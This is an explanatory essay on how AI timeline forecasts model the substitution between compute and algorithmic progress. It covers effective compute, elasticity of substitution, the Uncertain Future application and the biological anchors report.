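# How AI forecasting models represent the trade-off between hardware and software

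## What it means for hardware and software to substitute for each other

Forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, often the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. AI systems improve mainly when manufacturers build cheaper and faster chips and developers buy more of them, and when researchers find methods that get more out of each chip. A forecaster has to decide how these two kinds of progress combine, including whether better methods can make up for chips that stop getting cheaper, and whether a big enough computer can make up for ten years without a better method. Forecasting models differ considerably in what they assume about this, and in some the assumption is only implicit in the equations.

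### Compute, software progress and effective compute

In this literature, hardware means compute, the amount of computation available for some purpose. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. How many FLOP a developer can use depends on how many a dollar buys and how many dollars the developer spends, so a hardware forecast is partly a budget forecast. For example, Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, pointed out that waiting for human-level hardware to cost a thousand dollars instead of a million adds about fifteen years to the forecast date, even though someone would surely pay a million dollars for it.

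The same chips can be used for training compute, which goes into the run that produces a finished model; research compute, which goes into experiments that look for better methods; and inference compute, which goes into running the finished model. Writers who say "compute" without qualification usually mean training compute, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) observes, though some mean research compute. Here, C stands for training compute.

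Software progress is harder to measure because ideas have no natural unit. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, proposed holding performance fixed and measuring how much the compute needed to reach it falls. As their fixed level they used the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off a surge of interest in neural networks in 2012. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations required to train a network to that accuracy fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The two gains multiply, so on these figures matching AlexNet cost roughly 1/480 as much in 2019 as in 2012.

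The 44-fold gain depends on the exact accuracy chosen as the target. AlexNet had reached almost all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a faster rate for language models, with the compute needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in a newsletter essay that much of the gain probably comes from better training data, so it prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because it covers both data and algorithms.

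These measurements track the compute requirement, which is the training compute needed to reach a given capability with a given year's algorithms. The year matters because the requirement falls as algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes algorithmic efficiency as what determines the compute needed for a given performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute required for a given capability. In their example, the training compute needed to match the score of the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A in 2026 is 700 times A in 2019.

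Set A equal to 1 in some base year, multiply it by physical training compute, and the result is effective compute:

$$E = A \times C$$

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to do as well with base-year algorithms. It equals $A \times C$, where $C$ is physical compute and $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms relative to the base year. Let $R$ be the compute required with base-year algorithms. A forecaster can either calculate effective compute each year and find when it reaches $R$, or leave compute in physical units and divide $R$ by that year's $A$. Both methods give the same date, because $A \times C \geq R$ is the same condition as $C \geq R/A$.

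### The indifference-curve picture

About half of the forecasts that Grace could find in 2015 started from hardware. Forecasters estimated how much computation a human brain performs, extrapolated the falling price of computing until that much became affordable, and added a guess at how much longer the software would take. This procedure assumes that AI arrives once hardware and software each reach a certain level. Grace objected that, in practice, different mixtures of the two often produce the same behaviour. Her example was the board game Go, in which the strong program MoGo reached about the same Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) with 64 simulations as the weak program FatMan reached with 1,024. A poor program with a lot of hardware can therefore match a good program with little. FatMan probably needed less than sixteen times as much hardware as MoGo, however, since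 each of its simulations likely takes less.

On a graph with hardware on one axis and software on the other, an indifference curve joins all the combinations that give equal performance (for inputs to production, the more precise term is isoquant). Each level of performance has its own curve. Human-level AI is one of these curves, and the human brain is a single point on it, with the hardware and software that evolution produced. Technological progress is a path across the graph. It may cross the human-level curve far from the brain's point, with much less hardware than a brain if engineers write better software than evolution produced, or much more if they write worse software. Chess programs reached human level on far less than brain-equivalent hardware. This is a weak precedent, as Grace admitted, because brains did not evolve to play chess, though it is not obvious that they evolved to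 do AI research either.

How well hardware predicts when AI will arrive depends on the shape of the curve. If it takes an enormous improvement in software to save a small amount of hardware, AI arrives at about the same level of hardware however good the programmers are, and the hardware trend is a good guide to the date. The trend is of little use for predicting the date if a small improvement in software saves a huge amount of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either case, had seen suitable data only for parts of chess and Go, and acknowledged that this way of describing the trade-off might not be useful.

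AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a companion list of projects on hardware and software, calls substitution "a natural model" of the relationship but says that people estimating AI timelines did not commonly use it. The list proposes two direct ways to trace the trade-off curve. An AI researcher could try a 1980s benchmark using modern methods on 1980s hardware, or students taught nothing later than the neural networks of the 1970s and 1980s could work on modern machines. AI Impacts very roughly guessed that each project would take 2,000 hours.

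The same page lists five ways in which the picture might fail. "Hardware" and "software" may not be measurable enough for given amounts of each to produce a stable level of performance. Performance may depend heavily on other things, such as the training data or the particular kind of progress made. Different problems, and different metrics for the same problem, may behave differently. The curves may exist in a sense but be too inconsistent to reason with. And the combinations available at a given date may not form a neat rectangle, in which any known software can run on any affordable hardware.

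Hernandez and Brown defined software by the compute it saves, which resolves much of the difficulty of measuring it. However, this measures software only relative to a chosen capability, and the result may differ for another capability. Software also doesn't always multiply the value of hardware by a fixed amount, because some methods help only larger models. Epoch AI gives the examples of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and training models to reason at length before answering. Both would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, departs from a fixed multiplier in another way. It reduces the compute needed for capabilities that some larger model already has, but it does not let a developer reach new capabilities with the compute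 of that larger model.

### Thresholds, products and the CES function

A forecaster who wants numbers needs an equation for the curves. The simplest sets a threshold for each input, so that AI arrives when $C \geq C^*$ and $S \geq S^*$, where $S$ is the level of software in any units. The arrival date is then the later of the dates on which the two thresholds are met. If the hardware is ready in 2030 and the software in 2045, AI arrives in 2045, and having the hardware ready in 2020 would not change that. On the map, the curve is an L with its corner at the two thresholds, because a surplus of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

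It is easy to assume the threshold model by accident. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) explains that human-level hardware is of interest because, combined with software that is also at least human-level, it would give human-level AI. This is true on any of the models, because it only places one point on or beyond the curve. In the threshold model, reaching both levels is also necessary.

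With effective compute, the condition becomes $A \times C \geq E^*$. If a forecaster puts the target at $10^{30}$ effective FLOP and expects the largest training run to use $10^{27}$ physical FLOP, the software must be $10^{30} / 10^{27} = 1{,}000$ times as efficient as in the base year. If it is only 100 times as efficient, the run must use $10^{28}$ FLOP. If the run is limited to $10^{26}$ FLOP, the software must be 10,000 times as efficient. The time needed to close such a gap with software alone depends heavily on how fast software improves. If the compute requirement halves every eight months, a 1,000-fold gain takes about ten halvings, or a little under seven years. At Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, a factor of ten a year, it would take three years. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval, from two to fifty times a year, gives a range of ten years to less than two.

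Taking logarithms of the product gives $\log E = \log A + \log C$, which splits each year's growth in effective compute into a software part and a hardware part. If compute grows fourfold in a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and compute accounts for about 56 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This yearly contribution differs from a scenario weight, which is the probability that a forecaster gives to one account of how AI will be reached. A weight of 56 per cent on a hardware-driven account would mean that the forecaster thinks the account is 56 per cent likely to be true, whatever share of progress hardware contributes within it.

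The product form treats hardware and software as substitutes in the everyday sense, since enough of one makes up for any shortfall in the other. A tenfold gain in software is worth a tenfold gain in compute, so the trade-off curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Economists reserve the term "perfect substitutes" for inputs that add, like two brands of the same chip, where one unit of the first always replaces the same number of units of the second and a buyer can do without either brand. Hardware and software don't meet that definition in the product form, because the amount of one needed to replace a unit of the other changes along the curve, and the result is zero if either factor is zero.

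The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this difference. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs divided by the percentage change in the rate at which one can replace the other, as we move along a curve of equal output. For $E = A \times C$, that rate is $A/C$, the ratio of the inputs itself, so both change by the same percentage and σ = 1. For perfect substitutes, the rate never changes, so σ is infinite. The case with two thresholds has σ = 0.

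A production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES function, covers the whole range:

$$Y = \left[\gamma C^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) A^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here Y is output, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute, and ρ is the substitution parameter. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, where it is replaced by its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function $C^{\gamma}A^{1-\gamma}$. When the exponents are equal, this function has the same curves as $A \times C$. Unequal exponents would change how much more software is needed to offset a given loss of compute, but σ would still be 1.

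The effect of σ is easiest to see in an extreme case, where software efficiency increases by a factor of 1,000 and compute stays the same. Both inputs are measured relative to the base year and have equal weight.

| σ | ρ | Relation between the inputs | Output, relative to the base year | Does output have a ceiling if compute stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Fixed proportions (two thresholds) | 1 | Yes, at 1 |
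| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | 2.0 | Yes, at 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb–Douglas | 32 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes | 266 | No |
| ∞ | 1 | Perfect substitutes | 500 | No |

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits progress no matter how much the other grows. At 1 or above, progress may be slow but has no such limit. The product form sets σ to 1, so a forecaster who chooses it rules out a hard hardware bottleneck before looking at any data.

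A weakness of the CES function is that it assumes σ is constant, whatever the quantities of the inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) warns that economists use the function more for its convenient theoretical properties than for its empirical support, and that they often estimate it from data in which the ratio of the inputs varies by only a factor of about two. A thousandfold gap is far outside that range.

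### Three questions about substitution

People who argue about whether software can replace hardware often mean different things. One question is whether algorithms can replace compute in producing capability, which is what the product $E = A \times C$ represents. They can do so partly by definition, because A is the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed. The product also assumes that this factor is the same at every scale, which is an empirical claim. Epoch AI illustrates the assumption with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better algorithm shifts the whole line to the left without changing its slope. If the slope changes, A is no longer a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that measured gains depend strongly on the scale of compute and on the older model used for comparison.

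Whether researchers can replace compute in producing algorithms is a separate matter, with different inputs and a different output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which algorithms improve, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or automated. F is a CES function of the two, and θ is a constant for overall productivity. The exponent φ captures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones, and λ allows for the waste that comes from many people working in parallel. The σ inside F concerns people and experiments, and it can take any value whatever the relation between A and C. One may hold without contradiction that a thousandfold better algorithm would fully replace a thousandfold larger computer, and also that no number of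 researchers could find that algorithm without more machines to test their ideas on.

Whitfill and Wu describe the intuitions on both sides. More labour can substitute for experiments, because careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually have to be tested at scale, which takes compute however skilled the researcher is. The answer determines whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible, meaning accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, fixed research compute limits total research effort, however many automated researchers are added. Modellers have often simply assumed a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ to 1 between scientists and compute in its growth model and calls this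 "a substantial level of substitutability". That description is fair, though a σ of 1 is still far from perfect substitution.

It is unclear whether software progress would speed up if hardware progress slowed down. AI Impacts treats this as a separate question, about how progress in hardware and progress in software interact. A curve on the map shows which combinations of the two would be good enough, but not which path progress will take. The developer from before is stuck at $10^{27}$ FLOP, a factor of 1,000 short. Laboratories that cannot buy more chips might put more effort into algorithms, which would close the gap sooner than the old software trend implies. They might also carry on at the same pace. Or the shortage might limit their experiments too, which would slow software progress and make the gap take longer to close.

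*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and defends this as plausible and convenient. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests instead that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of new algorithms. Both positions are compatible with $E = A \times C$. A forecaster who uses this equation and extends the old software trend through a hardware slowdown is therefore also assuming that software progress does not depend on hardware, an assumption the equation does not support.

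## The Uncertain Future (2009): hardware and knowledge as separate thresholds

The Uncertain Future was a web application in which people entered their beliefs about technology and saw what those beliefs implied about the arrival of human-level AI. It gave hardware and software separate thresholds, using probability distributions instead of fixed levels. According to the notes published with its code (Singularity Institute, *Uncertain Future*), Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and five others wrote most of it in the summer of 2008. They worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute announced the release in December 2009.

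Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented the application as a remedy for futurists' tendency to tell one detailed story about the future and put too much confidence in it. Experts could use it to make forecasts, and members of the public could enter their own numbers and see what followed from them. Users had to give a separate probability distribution for each component of the forecast, so someone who expected Moore's law to end around 2020 also had to say how sure they were. Two people who disagreed about AI could then find the component on which they differed. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that if the assembled forecast is far from a user's overall impression, at least one of the two must be wrong.

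Users first gave the probability that human-level AI is possible in principle. They then estimated when Moore's law would level off, how much computing power a simulation of the brain would need, how much money the best-funded project would have, and when neuroscientists would know enough about the brain. A sixth question covered AI that does not copy the brain. Later questions dealt with nuclear war, other catastrophes and technologies that might make researchers more intelligent. The Uncertain Future showed published opinions beside the questions, and users could load most of them as answers.

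### The first-stage calculation

The answers to the first five questions produce a forecast for "neuromorphic AI", a software model of the human brain detailed enough to reproduce its general intelligence. Programmers would not have to understand how such a program worked, since they would be copying features of the brain and running them on a computer. In *A5 Math*, the page that sets out the calculation, the developers assume that someone builds this kind of AI as soon as three conditions hold: AI is possible in principle, the best-funded project has enough hardware, and there is enough knowledge of the brain. For any year T,

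$$P(\text{brain-like AI by } T) = P_1 \times P_2(T) \times P_3(T)$$

The probability that AI is possible is the same in every year, because whether AI is possible doesn't depend on the date. The probabilities that hardware and knowledge suffice rise over time. Suppose a user's answers give a 0.9 probability that AI is possible, a 0.5 probability that hardware suffices by 2040, and a 0.4 probability that knowledge suffices by then. The probability of brain-like AI by 2040 is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18.

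The hardware probability depends on three quantities. $V_1$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, $V_2$ is the best-funded project's budget in dollars, and $V_3$ is the computing power that brain-like AI requires. The hardware suffices if the project can afford what it needs:

$$P_2(T) = \Pr\left(V_1(T) \times V_2 > V_3\right) = \Pr\left(V_1(T) > V_3 / V_2\right)$$

The ratio $V_3/V_2$ is the price-performance at which the project can afford its computer. For example, if the brain requires $10^{15}$ operations per second and the project has \$10 million, each dollar must buy $10^8$ operations per second.

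Only $V_1$ changes from year to year. It grows exponentially while Moore's law continues, then gradually approaches a ceiling whose height depends on when the user expects the law to end. The user is uncertain about $V_2$ and $V_3$, but each has a single value for the whole period from 2010 to 2070. Both have lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms are normally distributed. The logarithm of $V_3/V_2$ is therefore also normal, and its mean is the difference between the means of the two logarithms, while its variance is the sum of their variances.

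If the standard deviation is one factor of ten for the required computing power and half a factor of ten for the budget, then it is about 1.1 factors of ten for the ratio. In the year when price-performance reaches the middle of that distribution, $P_2$ is 0.5. A further tenfold improvement, which takes five years if price-performance doubles every eighteen months, raises it to about 0.81. (This ignores the user's uncertainty about $V_1$.)

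A larger budget and cheaper chips can substitute for each other in this model, because it multiplies the budget by price-performance. The sample answers on the help page *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?* range from \$1 million or less for computers, if funders ignore general intelligence, to about \$500 million, if they treat it like the Human Genome Project. A project with \$500 million can afford its computer about eight and a half years before a project with \$10 million. Users cannot enter a budget that grows over time, so the model leaves out the possibility that investors spend more as AI begins to look achievable.

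For knowledge, the user gives a distribution over dates. It is lognormal in the number of years since 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began:

$$P_3(T) = \Phi\left(\frac{\log (T - 1950) - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. One ready-made answer, based on inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, has a mean of 1.8976 in base-10 logarithms, or 79 years, which puts the median date at 2029. Its standard deviation is 0.04, so the probability that knowledge suffices is about 10 per cent by 2020 and 92 per cent by 2040. The developers chose the lognormal shape because people are typically unsure of such quantities by orders of magnitude, and because it arises when many independent factors multiply.

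### Where substitution drops out

The Uncertain Future's formula multiplies probabilities, whereas $E = A \times C$ multiplies quantities to give effective compute. Changing $P_2$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and $P_3$ from 0.4 to 0.25 leaves the forecast at 0.18, so the two pairs of beliefs make AI equally likely. This does not mean that hardware and knowledge can substitute for each other, because in any single course of history AI cannot arrive until both are available.

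In the example, if hardware became so cheap that it was certain to suffice by 2040, the forecast would rise to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. More computing power could not raise it further, even if computers were a million times more powerful than a brain simulation needs. The model leaves out any use for the extra power, such as searching for a design that neuroscientists have failed to supply or running a crude brain model that needs far more computation.

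In the application, knowledge cannot substitute for hardware because $V_3$ does not fall. A better understanding of the brain ought to reduce the computing power needed to imitate it, since programmers would know what they could leave out. In the sample answers, Kurzweil estimated that doing the brain's work would take $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that simulating the whole brain at the level of detail planned by Blue Brain, a project to model brain tissue neuron by neuron, would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$. If engineers began with the detailed simulation and learned how to build the simpler one, they would need at least 20,000 times less hardware. The application treats this whole range as uncertainty about one fixed number.

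Users who expected the requirement to fall had no good way to enter that belief. Someone might think that brain-like AI would need $10^{18}$ operations per second with the methods of 2010, and that this requirement would halve every two years. By 2030 it would be about 1,000 times smaller, close to $10^{15}$. Entering the first figure would make the forecast for 2030 too pessimistic, while entering the second would make the forecast for 2010 too optimistic. A figure in between would be wrong in both years. Rayhawk and his co-authors say that they fixed the model's structure in advance and left only its parameters open, so no setting of the sliders could represent a falling requirement.

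In a later stage of the calculation, research can speed up, but the requirement still doesn't change. *A9 Math* covers technologies that would produce more capable scientists, such as repeated selection of embryos for genes linked to research ability. It measures the extra work in "science years". If AI would otherwise arrive in 2060, but enhanced scientists have done ten extra years' worth of work by 2050, AI arrives in 2050. Since the original date depends partly on hardware, the extra work implicitly brings forward both cheaper chips and better neuroscience by ten years.

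Researchers are the only input to research in this stage, which leaves out research compute. The Uncertain Future also assumes that a million people working for one year achieve as much as a thousand people working for a thousand years, which ignores the effort wasted when people work in parallel.

### AI that does not copy the brain

AI based on a theory of intelligence rather than on neurological data might need very different hardware from a brain simulation, and one would expect good ideas to save the most computing power on this route. According to *A6 Math*, the developers modeled it more simply than brain simulation, without splitting the question into parts. The user chooses one lognormal distribution of dates, again counted from 1950, and its cumulative probability in a given year is the probability that such AI exists by then.

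This route has no separate hardware term, so it has no rigid threshold either, and a user could have any trade-off in mind when choosing a date. One of the ready-made answers was based on an argument about hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs about $10^{14}$ operations per second, a tenth of what the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could do, and the developers translated this into a distribution with its median in 2020. But the model doesn't connect the date to the user's earlier answers. If the user goes back and makes Moore's law end ten years sooner, the forecast for brain-like AI gets later but the forecast for other AI doesn't change.

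The application then combines the two routes. Adding their probabilities would count the futures in which both succeed twice, so the developers subtract the overlap:

$$P(\text{AI}) = P_4 + P_5 - P_4 \times P_5$$

$P_4$ is the probability of brain-like AI, and $P_5$ is the probability of other kinds of AI. If $P_4$ is 0.18 and $P_5$ is, say, 0.30, the probability of AI by at least one route is 0.18 + 0.30 − (0.18 × 0.30) = 0.426. In the model, progress on one route does not help the other. Neuroscience that falls short of a full brain simulation therefore contributes nothing to AI designed from theory, although in practice researchers might well borrow from it. The MTAIR model of 2021 also has several routes to AI, with more detail in each.

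The last term, $P_4 \times P_5$, is correct only if success on one route is independent of success on the other. The routes are not fully independent if AI might be impossible in principle, because then both would fail. The user's answer about whether AI is possible affects only $P_4$. The other route uses a lognormal distribution, whose cumulative probability approaches 1 over time, so a user who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is impossible can only approximate this by choosing later or more uncertain dates.

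### The independence problem

The developers acknowledge in The Uncertain Future's FAQ that their assumption of independence was wrong. They give the example of brain-like AI, which would need both a very powerful computer and very detailed knowledge if every neuron had to be copied, but little of either if a coarse model were enough. They also note that a user who is too optimistic about technology in general will get several estimates wrong in the same direction.

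Correlation between hardware and knowledge can change the forecast substantially. In the 2040 example, if the two were as positively correlated as possible, the hardware would suffice in every future in which the knowledge does. The probability of having both would then be 0.4, the smaller of the two probabilities, instead of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Multiplying by the 0.9 probability that AI is possible gives 0.36, double the application's answer of 0.18 from the same three estimates.

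The correlation is less clearly positive than the developers suggest. A coarse model needs less computing power, but researchers have to work out which details of the brain don't matter, and this could take longer than copying all of them. If futures with low hardware requirements tend to have high knowledge requirements, the true figure is below 0.18 and could in principle be zero.

Correlation between the two routes has the opposite effect, because if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. With probabilities of 0.36 for brain-like AI and 0.30 for the other kind, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.552 if the routes are independent, but only 0.36 if they overlap as much as possible. So correcting the first assumption alone raises the overall forecast from 0.43 to 0.55, while correcting both could lower it to 0.36. The direction of the error depends on which correlations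 are strongest, and the application had no questions about any of them.

The developers defended their simplifications as necessary to keep the tool tractable. When users asked for more freedom over the shape of the distributions, they replied that "the world doesn't fit into a web app" and that extra parameters would add complications for little gain in realism. This is a reasonable answer to that request. It would also partly excuse the assumption of independence, since a user would find it much harder to estimate a correlation than a date.

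This excuse is weaker because the developers used a hidden variable to model catastrophes in the same application. *A8 Math* explains that this variable, "disaster-proneness", has one value for all years, so a world surprisingly prone to nuclear war in 2010 is still surprisingly prone to it in 2070. A similar variable for the level of detail that a brain simulation needs could have raised or lowered the hardware and knowledge requirements together, and users would have had to answer perhaps one more question.

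That would have fixed the correlation without allowing any substitution. Each future would still have one hardware requirement and one knowledge requirement, and AI would still need to meet both. To represent substitution, the developers would have had to make $V_3$ depend on how much neuroscientists know in each year. They could have done this by adding an arrow from knowledge to required computing power, because the model is a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Rayhawk and colleagues chose this form partly so that others could add connections later.

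## Biological anchors (2020): software as a yearly discount on the compute requirement

In The Uncertain Future, the hardware requirement stayed the same from 2010 to 2070. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020, then lowered that figure each year to allow for better algorithms. "Transformative" means that the system would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra circulated the report as a draft.

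The report works out when a developer could afford the training run. The condition is the one for effective compute, $C \geq R/A$, with 2020 as the base year. Physical compute is now the product of $F(t)$, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and $I(t)$, the number of dollars that the biggest spender will put into one run. The run is affordable once

$$F(t) \times I(t) \geq \frac{R}{A(t)}$$

Cotra was very unsure about $R$, the requirement with 2020 algorithms, and gave it a wide probability distribution. The other three quantities each follow a single path. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of compute forecasts, explains that all three paths are logistic curves, which grow exponentially at first and flatten as they approach a limit.

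### Six anchors for the requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took her reference points, or anchors, from biology. Her central estimate was that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She assumed that the model would need ten times as much, because the architectures of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. A neural network of the usual design running on $10^{16}$ FLOP per second would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training compute is then a product:

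$$\text{training FLOP} = \text{FLOP per second of experience} \times \text{seconds per example} \times \text{number of examples}$$

Cotra extrapolated the number of examples from existing networks and got roughly ten per parameter. If each example lasts one second, the requirement is about $10^{16} \times 1 \times 3 \times 10^{15} = 3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which she calls the effective horizon length. A model's next-word predictions can be scored immediately, but the results of managing a long project may not be clear for months. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and across that range the median requirement rises from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP. She therefore split the brain-based estimate into three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons.

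Of the other three anchors, the lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The genome anchor assumes a model that needs as much computation to run as before but has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Initial halving time | Largest total gain from algorithms |
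|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 20% | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 15% | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – | – |

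To choose the weights, Cotra started from the anchor that required the most computation, evolution. She thought it 90 per cent likely that this much computation or less would be enough. Machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. The training run for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, which she estimated was less than the computation in one second of evolutionary history. She gave 80 per cent to the long-horizon anchor and all those below it, and 35 per cent to the three lowest anchors together. That left 45 percentage points for the medium and long horizons. She gave 30 of them to the medium horizon because she expected researchers to find ways of teaching long tasks through shorter ones.

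Cotra also ruled out requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP in each distribution and made those between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$ less likely. AlphaStar's training run cost about \$1 million, and if a run of that size could produce transformative AI, some company would presumably have done it already. This change removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and about 10 per cent of the short-horizon one, but hardly changed the other distributions.

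### The yearly discount

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for AlexNet. She also used Grace's earlier study of six areas of computing, from which her adviser Paul Christiano inferred halving times of 13 to 36 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes her reasons for assuming slower progress. Image classification researchers have a clear benchmark to optimise, but nobody could directly measure progress towards a system that didn't exist. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She chose halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, admitted that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model, and expected many readers to change it.

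Suppose that the requirement is $10^{32}$ FLOP and halves every 2.5 years. After ten years it has halved four times:

$$\frac{10^{32}}{2^{10/2.5}} = \frac{10^{32}}{16} = 6.25 \times 10^{30}$$

A developer who can buy $6.25 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP that year can train the system, which would have taken sixteen times as much compute with 2020 algorithms.

The discount eventually runs out. Under the short-horizon anchor, algorithms can never be more than 100 times as efficient as in 2020, and a steady halving every three years would use up that gain by 2040. The evolution anchor allows a 100,000-fold gain, which would last until about 2053. The logistic curves take longer to use up these gains because they slow down near the limit, but late in the century nearly all progress comes from cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

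Hardware has more room to grow than software. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra expected price-performance to double every 2.5 years and to level off after a millionfold improvement by 2100. Spending on the largest training run would rise to at most 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy, compared with around 0.5 per cent of American GDP each for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. In an economy of \$20 trillion, 1 per cent is \$200 billion, or 200,000 times what AlphaStar cost. Hardware prices and spending together can contribute more than eleven factors of ten over the century, while algorithms contribute between two and five.

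The biological anchors report attributes most of its forecast progress to compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger nostalgebraist complained that the whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. This is an overstatement, because the report's price curve for compute levels off and budgets matter almost as much as prices.

### If chips stop improving

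Suppose that in the same example price-performance was also going to double every 2.5 years, for a 16-fold gain over the decade. If chips stop improving at the start, the developer can afford only a sixteenth of the planned computation. Algorithms would have to make up for the lost hardware gain as well as supply their own to meet the original date, cutting the requirement 256-fold, to about $3.9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. That takes eight halvings in ten years, or one every 15 months, close to the pace Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers.

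The model never generates this extra progress, because algorithmic efficiency depends only on the year. The requirement after ten years is $6.25 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP whether or not chips have stalled. The report assumes a "business-as-usual" trajectory for algorithms, spending and prices, in a passage quoted by Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. A stall in one trend therefore leaves the other two unchanged and delays the forecast. If chips stay stalled and spending also doubles every 2.5 years, spending and algorithms together take five more years to make up the missing factor of 16. If spending has already reached its ceiling, algorithms alone take ten years.

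A user who expects researchers to respond to the stall can enter a shorter halving time by hand, but this works only up to the cap on algorithmic gains. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the median requirement starts at $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP and cannot fall below $3 \times 10^{31}$. If chips stopped improving at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, roughly the level of 2023, \$200 billion would buy $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which is almost 400 times too little. Even if the economy and the budget grew tenfold, the training run would still be nearly 40 times too small. Algorithms and compute therefore have an elasticity of substitution of 1 until the cap, after which software progress cannot replace compute. In effect, each anchor contains a rigid hardware requirement like the one in The Uncertain Future, but at a lower level.

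Cotra did allow for one kind of compensation, but only within the hardware trend. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists how the price-performance of chips could improve about 144-fold in some twenty years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and designs specialised for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 comes from lower costs, partly because manufacturers whose designs change less often can sell each design for longer and spread the cost of research over more chips. If technical progress slows, chips could therefore keep getting cheaper for a while, and price-performance need not slow as much.

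### How the weights produce one forecast

For each anchor and each year, the model calculates the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the discounted requirement. It then multiplies each probability by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{affordable by } t) = \sum_i w_i \, P_i(t)$$

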